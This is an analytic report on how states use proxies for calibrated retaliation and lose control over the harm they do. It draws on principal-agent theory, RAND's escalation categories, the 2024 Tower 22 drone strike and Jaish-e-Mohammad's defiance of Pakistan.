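# Loss of sponsor control when proxies carry out retaliation

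## Retaliation through proxies and the idea of a calibrated response

A state that suffers an attack can retaliate through a militia, a hacker group or some other partner instead of its own army. The state that arms, funds, trains or directs such a partner is the *sponsor*. The partner is the *proxy*, a group outside the sponsor's own forces that uses violence or sabotage partly on the sponsor's behalf but nearly always has aims of its own as well. The state that the proxy retaliates against is the *adversary*.

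States often work through such groups. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan 2010) covers 285 rebel groups active since 1945. Of these, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign state, and another 30 had an alleged one. These groups were fighting their own governments, so the count shows that such links are common but does not measure retaliation. Counts of clashes between states can miss conflict through proxies. When Salehyan wrote, the dataset scholars most often used for such counts listed no clashes between Iran and Israel, although Iran had been backing Hamas and Hezbollah against Israel for some twenty years.

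Retaliation by proxy involves a chain of decisions. Suppose an adversary's aircraft destroy a radar station and kill ten soldiers. The injured government decides it must retaliate, and chooses to hit a similar station, killing at most a handful of military personnel and no civilians. It gives the task to a militia near the adversary's border, which picks the night, the weapon and perhaps the exact target. The adversary then has to work out who carried out the attack, who ordered it and what they intended, and it responds according to its conclusions. If the adversary strikes back, that strike is a *reprisal*. If the militia does more harm than the sponsor intended, or a different kind of harm, that is *overshoot*, and the sponsor may still suffer the consequences. The January 2024 drone strike on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, raised this problem acutely.

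The question now also applies to *AI projects*, meaning large efforts to build advanced AI together with their data centres, power supply, staff and model files, because data centres have become wartime targets. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran carried out those strikes itself, not through a proxy. Amazon's sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some strategists now propose that rival AI powers deter one another by threatening such facilities. If a threat were carried out, the injured state would be looking for a matching response.

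### Why states hand the task to a proxy

The first reason to use a proxy is to limit spending and casualties. A state that fights with its own forces spends heavily and loses soldiers, and voters tire of both. A sponsor still pays for equipment and training but, as Salehyan notes, it takes no casualties itself and so avoids the war-weariness they cause.

Proxies can also extend a sponsor's reach. Local fighters know the terrain, the population and the targets better than a foreign army does, and a group abroad can sometimes strike where the sponsor's own forces would have no chance of success. Berkowitz (2018), in *Dangerous Delegation*, a dissertation on state sponsorship of terrorism, gives the example of Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, which backed the Irish Republican Army among other groups. Berkowitz interprets this support as a substitute for conventional attacks on the United States and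 the United Kingdom, which Libya was far too weak to attempt.

For retaliation, the most important reason to use a proxy is *deniability*, the sponsor's ability to dispute that it ordered an attack. Fighters with local roots and grievances of their own make it harder to tell who started the conflict. Other governments also seem more willing to overlook sponsorship than invasion. Salehyan gives the example of Colombia's 2008 raid on a base in Ecuador used by the FARC, a Colombian rebel group. Governments in the region promptly condemned Colombia for crossing the border, but did not condemn Ecuador and Venezuela despite evidence that they had been supporting the FARC.

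A denial can be useful even if it convinces no one, because an adversary that would rather not fight the sponsor can choose to accept it. Proxies might therefore help keep conflicts small, and the history of the Cold War offers some support for this. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that none of that era's proxy wars turned into a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They attribute this partly to the loose connection between patron and proxy, and also to direct communication between the two governments, hours in which to decide, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They think the risk was high despite this record, and that leaders managed it, at times only just. They expect autonomous weapons and shorter decision times to weaken both deniability and the loose connection that once helped.

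Gaddafi's sponsorship of proxies brought Libya US military strikes, international sanctions and a ruined reputation, and Berkowitz judges that it achieved few of his goals, if any. He had almost entirely given it up by the last decades of his rule.

Salehyan also conjectures, without testing it, that states delegate when the stakes are fairly low and use their own forces when they must achieve something quickly and decisively, because they then need to keep control. A government retaliating for a serious attack has reason to use a proxy if it wants to avoid open war, but the need to get the level of harm exactly right is a strong reason to use its own forces.

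### What a calibrated response requires

A *calibrated response* is retaliation limited to a chosen level of harm, so that it answers an attack without provoking a larger one. Someone must choose the level, whoever carries out the retaliation must keep to it, and the adversary must be able to tell what it was.

Strategists have long compared the severity of attacks and responses using an *escalation ladder*, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to severe, which lets a government judge whether its response goes further than the attack. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn drew up a ladder of 44 rungs in 1965, and more than half of them involved some use of nuclear weapons. The simplest way to stay on the same rung is to reply in kind. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation that the American research organisation RAND prepared for the US Air Force, gives an example from the First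 World War, when the Allies answered German gas attacks with gas of their own and neither side regarded this as a significant escalation.

Often, though, the injured state cannot reply in kind, because it lacks the weapon or its adversary lacks an equivalent target. The government must then compare unlike harms, and an escalation ladder is a poor guide for doing so. RAND asks whether the first conventional bombing of a city would look worse than the first gas attack on a military target, and offers no general answer. It also objects that climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas conflicts often grow worse without anyone intending it. RAND prefers the image of crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

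A regular army has rules of engagement (standing orders on when, and against what, soldiers may use force) and officers who can punish anyone who breaks them, whereas a proxy asked to retaliate uses its weapons according to its own judgement.

The adversary can misread a strike even when the executor carries it out perfectly. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target in western Bosnia for purely practical reasons. But it was the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took it for a major escalation. RAND argues more generally that thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved. A government can cross one without changing the amount of damage it does.

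A proxy makes the reading harder, and here the aims of the sponsor pull against each other. To get credit for restraint, a sponsor has to let the adversary know that it chose the level of harm. To keep its deniability, it has to dispute that it chose anything. It can hint, or pass a private message through a third country, but the more clearly it explains the strike the more fully it owns it. (This is an inference from the two definitions. Neither RAND nor Salehyan puts it this way.)

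Control also affects bargaining. Salehyan argues that an adversary has no incentive to make concessions to a sponsor that cannot restrain the fighters, because the sponsor cannot deliver the calm it offers in return.

### The principal-agent problem

The *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone to act as one wishes when that person has different aims and cannot be fully observed. Here the sponsor is the principal, who hands over the task, and the proxy is the agent, who takes it on. A homeowner who hires a builder faces the same problem. Before the job starts, the owner cannot be sure that the builder is competent or honest. Once it has started, the owner is away at work all day and does not see how the building is done.

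*Adverse selection* occurs when a sponsor picks a bad partner because it cannot tell beforehand what the partner is like. Laurent Kabila of the Congo is an example. Cuba sent Che Guevara to help his rebellion in 1965, and Guevara advised against backing him, finding him "too addicted to drink and women". In the 1990s Rwanda armed and financed Kabila, hoping for a friendly government next door. He took power, threw out his Rwandan advisers and began arming insurgents fighting the Rwandan government.

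*Agency slack*, the second half, occurs when a proxy that has weapons and the sponsor's backing does something the sponsor does not want and may not learn of in time. In the 1960s Jordan hosted Palestinian armed groups, some of which launched raids into Israel without Jordan's permission and provoked Israeli reprisals. When one faction landed hijacked airliners in Jordan against the government's wishes, the government broke with the groups and, from September 1970, drove them out by force. This is the closest of Salehyan's cases to the subject of this report, because the state suffered reprisals for raids it had not authorised.

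Sponsors cannot enforce their agreements with proxies in court, but they have other means of control. They can screen partners through long training, or choose ethnic kin, whose language they share and whose loyalties they think they understand. They can post advisers to monitor a unit, or threaten to cut off money or sanctuary. Each method has drawbacks. Advisers are especially awkward for a sponsor that wants deniability, since a captured adviser is evidence of its involvement. Cutting off a proxy weakens a force the sponsor uses, and the threat means less to a group with several patrons, such as the Angolan rebels of UNITA, who drew support from both the United States and South Africa.

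This does not mean that sponsors usually lose control of their proxies. Berkowitz cites earlier statistical work in which state-sponsored terrorist groups killed fewer people on average than unsponsored ones and were more willing to negotiate. Sponsors may be restraining these groups, or they may prefer to back groups that are already more restrained. Either way, the finding concerns averages, and a calibrated response can fail because of a single attack that is deadlier than the sponsor intended.

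### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It distinguishes three ways this happens, and each needs a different remedy.

*Deliberate escalation* is a choice, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British economy. Germany accepted the risk that neutral states would object. The United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected. The remedy is to deter the other side by persuading it that the consequences will be too severe or that the step will not work.

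*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a state acts deliberately without realising that the act crosses a line its adversary cares about. In 1950 United Nations forces pushed north through Korea, and China entered the war. Historians long supposed that the forces' approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, much further south. If that is right, people misjudged where China's line was even after the event. Threats do not prevent this kind of mistake. The remedy is to make thresholds clear, as the United States did when it warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. States are often reluctant to do this because explaining where they are sensitive can reveal where they are weak.

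*Accidental escalation* results from something the leadership never intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. RAND also includes cases where forces misunderstand what their leaders want, or understand it and disregard it. The remedy is to manage one's own forces through clear rules, enforcement and training.

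RAND was writing mainly about states and their own armed forces, but its categories also fit the militia and the radar station. If the militia's drone strays into a block of flats, the escalation is accidental. The escalation is inadvertent if the militia hits the station as instructed, but the station is also part of the adversary's early warning against nuclear attack and its loss makes the adversary fear a first strike. If the militia's commander wants a wider war and sends the drone into a crowded barracks, the escalation is deliberate on his part but accidental for the sponsor, because the people carrying out the sponsor's policy disregarded it. The adversary may well assume that the sponsor chose to escalate.

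Measures for preventing escalation do not work as well with proxies. Deterrence works on whoever makes the decision, and when a proxy acts without its sponsor's approval, that is a militia commander who may welcome the punishment the adversary threatens. Preventing accidents requires a chain of command, but a sponsor who wants deniability has reason to limit written records, officers and direct orders. RAND warns that even between ordinary armies these measures can interfere with each other, for instance when preparations meant to deter an enemy make accidents more likely.

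An essay published by CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That seems fair, and the London bombing is consistent with it, since the German crews made an error but the raid on Berlin was ordered. Sponsors still have reason to worry, because policymakers also authorise reprisals, and a reprisal can do a sponsor a great deal of damage without ever becoming a war.

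## The Tower 22 drone strike of January 2024

The strike on Tower 22 led to heavy US reprisals but not to a war. On 28 January 2024 a militia backed by Iran flew an attack drone into the sleeping quarters of a small US base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. Five days later US bombers hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and on 7 February a US drone killed a senior militia commander in Baghdad. Iran was the sponsor, several Iraqi militias were its proxies, and the United States was the adversary. Iran denied involvement, and analysts still disagree about how much control it had over the people who launched the drone.

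### The campaign before the strike

In October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Within weeks, Iraqi militias allied with Iran were firing rockets, missiles and drones at US troops. The United States had about 2,500 soldiers in Iraq and 900 in Syria to help local forces fight the Islamic State. The militias presented their attacks as opposition to Israel's war, but they had wanted American troops out of Iraq for years.

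Most of the claims of responsibility came from a body calling itself the Islamic Resistance in Iraq. The US State Department regards it as a front for several militias, most prominently Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi group distinct from Lebanon's Hezbollah. The others include Harakat Hezbollah al-Nujaba (Nujaba), Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada and Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya. Some of these groups also belong to the Popular Mobilization Forces, an official Iraqi security force, so Iraq's prime minister formally commands some of the fighters who were attacking his American partners.

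By the end of January, the Pentagon had counted at least 165 attacks since mid-October, 66 in Iraq and 98 in Syria, according to *US sees ‘footprints’ of Iran-backed group in Tower 22 drone attack* (Demarest, 2024). The remaining one was in Jordan, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Before 28 January, the attacks had injured about 70 US and coalition troops, most of them lightly, and killed no American soldiers.

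The campaign got results even without deaths. The Critical Threats Project's *Iran Updates February 2024* (2024), a daily log by a US research group, summarises a Pentagon inspector general's report on its effects. According to the report, US commanders moved resources from the fight against Islamic State to protecting their own troops, cancelled or delayed meetings with Iraqi officials, and evacuated some personnel.

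Militias attacked US forces in Iraq 33 times before the United States struck back there, and it did so only after Kataib Hezbollah fired a ballistic missile at a US position in late November 2023. The exchanges escalated in January. On 5 January a US strike in Baghdad killed a senior Nujaba leader, and on 20 January militias fired ballistic missiles and rockets at Al Asad, an air base in Iraq. On 23 January US aircraft hit three Kataib Hezbollah facilities. *Iran Update, January 29, 2024* (Ganzeveld, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kataib Hezbollah responded on 25 January by announcing that it would extend its attacks to more US interests in Iraq and the wider Middle East. The drone hit Tower 22 on 28 January.

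This retaliation was looser than in the radar-station example, in which a state answers a single attack on itself, but it still had a limit. US officials believed Iran was taking a calibrated approach meant to avoid all-out war. Jonathan Lord, a Middle East specialist at CNAS, described Iran as escalating only as far as it could without forcing the United States or Israel to respond heavily.

### The morning of 28 January

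Tower 22 stands where Jordan meets Syria and Iraq. It housed about 350 troops and supported a larger US garrison at Tanf, 13 miles away in Syria. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation of the attack under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Army withheld over half of the file's more than 4,500 pages.

Just after 4 a.m. the base received an intelligence report that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. At 5:30 the team was following a US surveillance drone as it came in to land. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered the base to take cover. At 5:35 the drone exploded in the living quarters, killing Sergeant William Rivers, Sergeant Kennedy Sanders and Sergeant Breonna Moffett.

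Early press accounts relayed by Ganzeveld and colleagues said that the attacking drone got past the defences by following a returning American drone. The Army's investigators found a failure on watch. Soldiers told them that they had seen two objects on the screen and judged them to be birds, or too far away to matter. An enlisted leader rather than an officer ran the night shift, and the crew did not feel empowered to make important decisions. Investigators also thought that the militants might have timed their drone to arrive as the American one landed.

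Commanders above the watch team were also responsible. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the command for the Middle East, refused the base an air-defence system able to shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The command also refused a radar better suited to finding drones. That left Tower 22 with electronic jammers as its only defence against them. Later on the morning of the attack, an air-defence system at Tanf shot down another drone, which suggests the system Tower 22 had asked for might have changed the outcome. Army officials told the Sanders family that four officers had faced disciplinary action.

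US officials said in the first days that at least 47 people were wounded. In April 2025 the Post, drawing on the Army's file, reported more than 70. Part of the increase may be because doctors were still checking soldiers for brain injuries when the first figure came out. By the later figure, one drone wounded about as many people as all the earlier attacks combined.

The harm therefore depended a good deal on what the Americans did. The militia chose the weapon, the hour and probably the building, but a working alarm four minutes earlier would have sent people to the bunkers. A sponsor in Tehran could not have known that the night shift was distracted, and the men who launched the drone probably could not have known either.

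### From Qaani's visit to the lull

Esmail Qaani commands the Quds Force, the arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with allied armed groups abroad. *Iraqi armed groups dial down US attacks on request of Iran commander* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Arab News and based on fifteen Iranian, Iraqi and diplomatic sources, describes his meeting with representatives of several militias at Baghdad airport on 29 January. He stayed at the airport throughout the visit because he feared for his safety, as a US drone had killed his predecessor, Qassem Soleimani, just outside it in 2020.

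Ten of the sources said he told the militias that shedding American blood risked a heavy US response, and that they should lie low to avoid strikes on their commanders, on important infrastructure or on Iran itself. Five sources also said that the Iraqi government, which wanted to keep other countries from fighting on its territory, had asked Iran to help restrain the groups.

Most of the factions agreed. On 30 January Kataib Hezbollah's leader, Abu Hussein al-Hamidawi, announced that the group was suspending its operations against US forces to avoid embarrassing the Iraqi government. The Washington Institute's *Kataib Hezbollah Secretary-General Tries to Forestall U.S. Strikes* reproduces the statement in full. Hamidawi insisted that his group had acted of its own free will. He wrote that its allies, especially those in Iran, did not know how it fought and often objected to its pressure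 on American forces. He also told his fighters to use only passive defence for the time being if the Americans attacked them.

Accounts differ on when Qaani arrived in Baghdad, and the date affects how much credit he deserves for Kataib Hezbollah's de-escalation. Reuters' sources put the meeting on 29 January. Ganzeveld and colleagues mention claims, which they could not verify, that he was in Baghdad on the 28th. The Washington Institute's *Explaining Apparent Muqawama De-Escalation Since January 28* (*muqawama* is Arabic for "resistance", the militias' name for themselves) dates his arrival to the 30th and describes Kataib Hezbollah as easing off before then. If that is right, his visit may have confirmed a decision that Kataib Hezbollah, or Tehran, had already taken. The Reuters account has more sources, including a senior militia commander who thought only Qaani could have persuaded Kataib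 Hezbollah to stop.

Nujaba refused, arguing that only force would make the Americans leave. The Washington Institute pieced together the next few days from the militias' claims on social media. On 29 January a rocket crew, probably Nujaba's, abandoned its vehicle near the Syrian border when Iraqi forces disturbed it. The next day a drone crashed near Kirkuk soon after take-off. On 31 January Nujaba claimed, in its own name, a drone attack on Harir air base in northern Iraq, but the Institute found no evidence of one. Sabereen News, an outlet that the Institute considers firmly under Iranian control, disavowed the claim. Nujaba and Kataib Hezbollah then quarrelled, and Sabereen closed for a time. By 2 February, in the Institute's assessment, control of the Islamic Resistance in Iraq's social media account had passed from Kataib Hezbollah to Nujaba.

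The United States retaliated despite the suspension. On the night of 2 February, US aircraft, including two B-1 bombers flown from Texas, dropped 125 precision munitions on 85 targets at seven sites, three in Iraq and four in Syria. The targets belonged to the Quds Force and the militias, and included command centres and stores of drones and rockets. Iraqi officials reported 16 fighters killed in Iraq. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, put the deaths in Syria at about 35. Iran and the militias had used the five days between the drone attack and the US response to prepare. The Critical Threats Project cites a Reuters report that the Revolutionary Guards had pulled senior and mid-ranking officers out of Syria before the strikes.

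On 7 February a US drone hit a car in eastern Baghdad and killed Abu Baqir al-Saadi, a Kataib Hezbollah commander who reportedly ran the group's operations in Syria. The US military presented the strike as a response to the deaths at Tower 22. By then Kataib Hezbollah had kept to its suspension of attacks for a week but had still lost men and facilities. At the funeral one of its senior officials vowed a response but did not announce a return to violence. He defined revenge as the departure of all foreign forces from Iraq.

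The militias had attacked US forces more than 20 times in the two weeks before Qaani's visit. After 4 February they claimed no attacks on US forces for the rest of the period covered by the Critical Threats Project's February log. But the log also records two attacks in eastern Syria. Regional and Syrian outlets reported a drone strike on US forces at the al-Omar oil field on 8 February, and there was an attempted drone attack on another US site on 11 February. On 26 February several militias signalled that they would resume attacks, but the Project's analysts still judged on the 27th that the pause was holding. Iraq and the United States had reopened talks on 6 February about the future of the American troops, which gave some of the militias' political allies a reason to prefer quiet.

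### Which militia launched the drone

The attack was first attributed to Kataib Hezbollah. On 29 January Sabrina Singh, a Pentagon spokeswoman, said it had the group's "footprints", which suggested a resemblance to earlier attacks but left some room for error. Western media reported that Kataib Hezbollah had launched the drone from Rutba, in western Iraq. The Washington Institute added that Tower 22 lay in the area where Kataib Hezbollah was responsible for attacks on Americans. On 31 January the US government formally blamed the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, an umbrella name for several militias, including Kataib Hezbollah.

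In June 2024 the State Department sanctioned Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya (HAAA), one of the smaller members of the umbrella, and its leader. Lee's *US Designates Iraq-based, Iran-aligned Militia* reprints the Department's statement, which lists among the umbrella's claimed attacks the "drone attack involving HAAA that killed three U.S. service members at Tower 22". A Department spokesperson quoted in The New Region also said the group "was involved". The official notice, *Specially Designated Global Terrorist Designations of Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya*, lists seven other names for the group, including "Honesty and Giving Entity".

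The word "involving" allows for other participants, so the earlier suspicion of Kataib Hezbollah could also be correct. Kataib Hezbollah, the dominant militia in that area, might have planned or approved an attack that a smaller group then launched. That would have put another set of people between Tehran and the drone who could alter the instructions. This is an inference, and the published American statements do not describe any such division of labour.

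The United States killed a Kataib Hezbollah commander over the deaths in Jordan four months before it publicly named Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya, the only militia that the State Department has publicly tied to the launch by name. US intelligence may have known about the smaller group's part all along, but the best-known reprisal was still against a different militia.

The State Department's *Terrorist Designations of Four Iran-Aligned Militia Groups* (2025) raised Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya, Nujaba and two other militias to the more serious category of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. It accuses Iran of giving support that enables the militias to plan and carry out attacks, and notes that they typically use front names. This accusation of sponsorship does not amount to alleging that Iran ordered any particular strike.

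### The case that Iran lost control

The most direct evidence comes from American intelligence. In *US sees signs Iran is worried about escalating proxy attacks*, a CNN report from the week of the strike, Bertrand and Lillis write that officials citing this intelligence believed the attack had surprised Tehran and worried its political leaders. One person familiar with the intelligence told them that the militias had their own "parochial interests" and varied widely in their loyalty to Iran.

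Whether Iran's reported surprise at the strike shows a loss of control depends on who was surprised, and by what. Iran's political leaders are not the Quds Force officers who deal with the militias, so a minister could have been astonished by something an officer had approved. The Critical Threats Project made this objection to similar press reports that week, which it thought treated the Iranian regime as a single body when it has several factions. The surprise might have been about the dead soldiers or the choice of a target in Jordan, but not about an attack as such, since militias armed by Iran had been firing at American bases for more than three months. If it was about the deaths, Iran had misjudged the risk of a campaign it knew about, which is a different failing from losing control of the people running it.

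Kataib Hezbollah's statement that Iran often objected to its attacks does little to settle whether Iran had lost control of the group. The statement came while Washington was choosing targets, and a loyal proxy would have published the same thing to shield its sponsor. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 30, 2024* (2024) called it an information operation. The Washington Institute pointed out that an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards sits on Kataib Hezbollah's governing council, and that the group had strictly observed the temporary truce in Gaza in late 2023. But a group that Iran could not restrain would also have had reason to publish the statement.

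Two sources linked to the Revolutionary Guards told The New York Times that Kataib Hezbollah and Nujaba had both "fiercely resisted" Qaani's order, according to a summary by the Critical Threats Project. They said the two groups agreed only after senior Shia clerics in the Iraqi city of Najaf and Iraqi politicians, including the prime minister, persuaded them. The Project's analysts doubted this account because Kataib Hezbollah announced its suspension about a day after the meeting, and because both groups profess loyalty to Iran's supreme leader, whom Qaani represents, and owe none to the clerics in Najaf.

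The timing argument is weakened by the fact that Baghdad was pressing the militias in the same few days. Arab News' *Iraq’s Kataib Hezbollah suspends attacks on US forces* (2024) quotes an Iraqi official who credited the suspension to intensive contacts between his government, the Americans and the armed groups. All the sources had motives for their accounts. Officials in Baghdad wanted credit for the calm, as perhaps did the Iranians who talked to Reuters, while men linked to the Revolutionary Guards had reason to make Iran look less in command than it was. The Project itself acknowledged that Iraqi pressure might have reinforced Qaani's order.

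Nujaba's public refusal to de-escalate is the best evidence for a loss of control. It contradicted the Quds Force commander's instruction and caused a visible quarrel with Kataib Hezbollah. A senior Iranian security official conceded to Reuters that the commander's visit had not fully succeeded because not every group had agreed to de-escalate.

A general loss of control does not easily explain how fast the rest stopped. Militias that had been attacking US forces more than once a day stopped within a week, and Kataib Hezbollah, the group with the most to avenge, stayed quiet after two American strikes on it. Iran had restrained militias before. Ganzeveld and colleagues note that Iraqi militias stopped threatening US forces after a visit by Qaani in June 2023.

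Fear of the United States, rather than obedience to Iran, could explain part of the lull in attacks. Lord told CNN that the mere expectation of a heavier American response had deterred Kataib Hezbollah before the US had "fired a shot". Qaani's warning and the militia's own interest both favoured stopping, so the pause on 30 January is weak evidence of which one moved the group. Its restraint after 7 February is stronger evidence of Iranian influence, because by then it had already suffered the punishment that the pause was meant to avert. Even then, it may simply have feared worse.

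### The case that Iran kept substantial control

Shortly after Saadi's death, the Washington Institute offered a rival account as a hypothesis that events could disprove. In this account, the Quds Force had spent several weeks in January "pushing the envelope" with increasingly risky attacks, then reversed course after the deaths in Jordan to keep the United States from striking Iran. Kataib Hezbollah acted as a disciplined subordinate, accepting the blame and the American strikes. After some days of wrangling, Nujaba received permission to continue its attacks at a low tempo, using less provocative methods and only inside Syria.

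To its credit, the Institute made predictions. If its theory was mostly right, Kataib Hezbollah would not retaliate for the killing of Saadi, and any further attacks would be small, carried out by Nujaba, and in Syria. If it was wrong, attacks might escalate in Iraq, Syria or both. Events during the rest of February mostly fit the theory. Kataib Hezbollah did not resume its attacks, and the attack reported on 8 February and the attempt on 11 February were both in Syria, though nobody firmly tied either to Nujaba, and the threats of 26 February fit less well.

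One attack in early February bears on whether proxies can control how much harm they do. It killed members of the Syrian Democratic Forces, America's local partners in Syria, on a site they shared with US troops. The Institute thought that the attackers, whom it took to be from Nujaba, had deliberately aimed at the Syrians and were accurate enough to have killed Americans instead. If so, the most defiant militia could control how much harm it did, and was doing so. But a drone that hit the wrong building by accident would have left the same evidence.

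The theory explains Nujaba's defiance a little too easily. Nujaba claimed attacks in its own name, quarrelled with an outlet that Iran controlled and took over the umbrella group's media account. The Institute interprets the outcome as permission that Iran granted, but it could equally have been a compromise that Iran accepted because it could not get Nujaba to stop. The record of attacks would look the same in either case, so the theory's predictions do not distinguish between the two explanations.

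A second weakness is that nearly all the evidence for Iranian control comes from after 28 January, when Iran was trying to stop the attacks. The claim that Iran had deliberately been raising the risk before then rests mainly on the attacks becoming more dangerous, which would also have happened if the militias were escalating for their own reasons. Kataib Hezbollah had its losses of 23 January to avenge, and it was competing with Nujaba to be the public face of the "resistance". The theory also doesn't explain why Iran, if it was managing the risk closely, would have allowed a strike likely to provoke American bombing of its own officers. Iran may have judged the risk acceptable and been wrong, which would also fit the reports of surprise in Tehran.

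On 18 February, Critical Threats Project analysts wrote that Qaani's visit showed how much control Iran had over its network. By 27 February, after the New York Times account, they wrote that the visit showed both the extent and the limits of that control, an assessment that fits the evidence better.

Some of the disagreement disappears once one distinguishes the power to stop a campaign from the power to control how much harm each attack does. Iran could quiet most of the militias within days, with help from Baghdad and from the American threat, though it could not fully quiet Nujaba. There is much less evidence that it could control the harm from each attack. Lord observed that the Tower 22 attack resembled the 150 or more before it but differed in its results. He also thought that the militias had been "trying to kill Americans for months". American defences and luck had kept the toll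 down, and with attacks coming almost daily, neither could be relied on indefinitely.

In RAND's terms, the escalation was probably accidental for Iran's leaders, although they had accepted the campaign that made it possible, and it may well have been deliberate for whoever launched the drone. It is unclear whether Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya obeyed or defied instructions. Almost all the evidence about obedience and defiance concerns Kataib Hezbollah and Nujaba, and published accounts do not show what instructions the smaller group had received, or from whom.

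## Why proxies do not carry out a sponsor's orders as given

There is more evidence about who wanted what in an attack in New Delhi twenty-two years before Tower 22. On 13 December 2001, gunmen from Jaish-e-Mohammad got into the Indian Parliament and killed six policemen. The police shot five of the attackers dead. *Fragile Proxies* (Popovic 2014), a dissertation on rebel groups that turn against their sponsors, opens with the case. Jaish-e-Mohammad was a militant group fighting Indian rule in Kashmir, and Pakistan had sponsored it since the late 1990s. Pakistan's ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, reportedly knew nothing of the plan and was outraged, because he did not want to escalate the conflict with India. India mobilised its army, peace talks stalled, and the two countries came close to war.

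Musharraf would have professed surprise whether or not he felt it, but later events suggest a real break. In January 2002, under pressure from India and the United States, Pakistan banned Jaish and several other groups, froze their accounts and detained their leaders. It soon released the leaders on condition that they keep a low profile and stop crossing into Indian-controlled Kashmir. Lashkar-e-Taiba complied, but Jaish did not. In December 2003 a bomb under a bridge in Rawalpindi narrowly missed Musharraf's convoy, and less than two weeks later suicide bombers attacked it. The plotters came from Jaish and another militant group.

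Pakistan made the same demand of two groups it sponsored at the same time. One obeyed, but members of the other tried to kill the head of state. Because the order was the same, the difference must come from the groups themselves and from Pakistan's control over each of them.

### What proxies want for themselves

Most armed groups want to survive, and this often makes them careful. In early 2024, US intelligence agencies judged that Hezbollah was calibrating its attacks on northern Israel to avoid a wider war that would devastate both the group and Lebanon (annual assessment, excerpted in USIP's *2024 U.S. Intelligence Report on Iran*, 2024). Iran also wanted to avoid a wider war. When a proxy's interests coincide with its sponsor's, the proxy behaves as if it were obeying, and the sponsor learns little about what the proxy would do if their interests diverged.

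A proxy may also desert its sponsor to survive. The Contras, whom the United States backed against Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s, came to fear that Washington would drop them as the Cold War waned. Salehyan writes that this fear made them more open to peace talks with the Sandinistas.

Many proxies also want power at home. The Palestinian groups that Jordan hosted in the 1960s carried weapons openly, ran police checkpoints and collected "taxes", and effectively became a rival government. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen with Iranian help, attacked shipping in the Red Sea during the Gaza war. *The enduring problem with proxies*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, attributes those attacks to the war itself, long-standing Yemeni solidarity with Palestinians, and the Houthis' own opposition to an American-backed regional order. A group with supporters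 at home has reason to attack the targets they favor, even if its sponsor would have chosen others.

Fighters also have their own dead to avenge. In the radar-station example, the sponsor wants to answer for ten soldiers, but the militia's commander may be thinking of a brother the adversary killed the year before, and he will judge how much harm is enough by that loss. Nujaba, the Iraqi militia that refused to stop after Tower 22, had lost a senior leader to an American strike earlier that month. It gave a political reason for refusing, and nobody outside the group can say how much revenge influenced the decision.

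Rivalry adds to the pressure, because militias in the same country compete for recruits, money and the sponsor's favour. An attack that kills soldiers probably wins more of these than one that wrecks an empty hangar. Popovic found that sponsored groups were about two and a half times as likely to defy or desert their sponsors in wars with more than one rebel group as in wars with only one.

Claiming attacks is another source of conflict, because a group gains prestige by doing so, while its sponsor can deny involvement most easily if nobody does. Front names such as the Islamic Resistance in Iraq look like a compromise, since supporters can guess which group was responsible and the sponsor can still dispute the connection.

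Berkowitz notes that sponsored groups have often changed the targets of their attacks, escalated low-level conflicts, or failed publicly at important operations. Even a failed attack can undermine a calibrated response, because it may provoke the adversary without doing the harm meant to answer the original attack.

### Which groups a sponsor ends up with

Sponsors would avoid much of this trouble by choosing like-minded proxies, but groups with views at the fringes of their society are more likely to seek foreign support because they have less local support to lose. Salehyan expects rebels to prefer local support where they can get it, since foreign money reduces their independence and can make them look like another country's agents. The Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, lost credibility with many Iranians because it was based in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and relied on Iraqi supplies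 while Iraq was at war with Iran.

Groups funded from abroad also have less reason to hold back. They depend less on their neighbours for food, recruits and hiding places, so they can worry less about what the adversary's reprisals will do to those neighbours.

Retaliation probably narrows the choice of proxy further, because it requires a group that will attack a dangerous state at short notice, for a cause that is partly someone else's. Cautious groups will decline, or accept and do very little. Groups that accept eagerly probably wanted to attack anyway, and they have their own idea of how much harm is enough. The willingness that makes a group useful to the sponsor therefore tends to make it hard to restrain. This is an inference, and Berkowitz reports a lower average death toll for sponsored groups, which counts against it.

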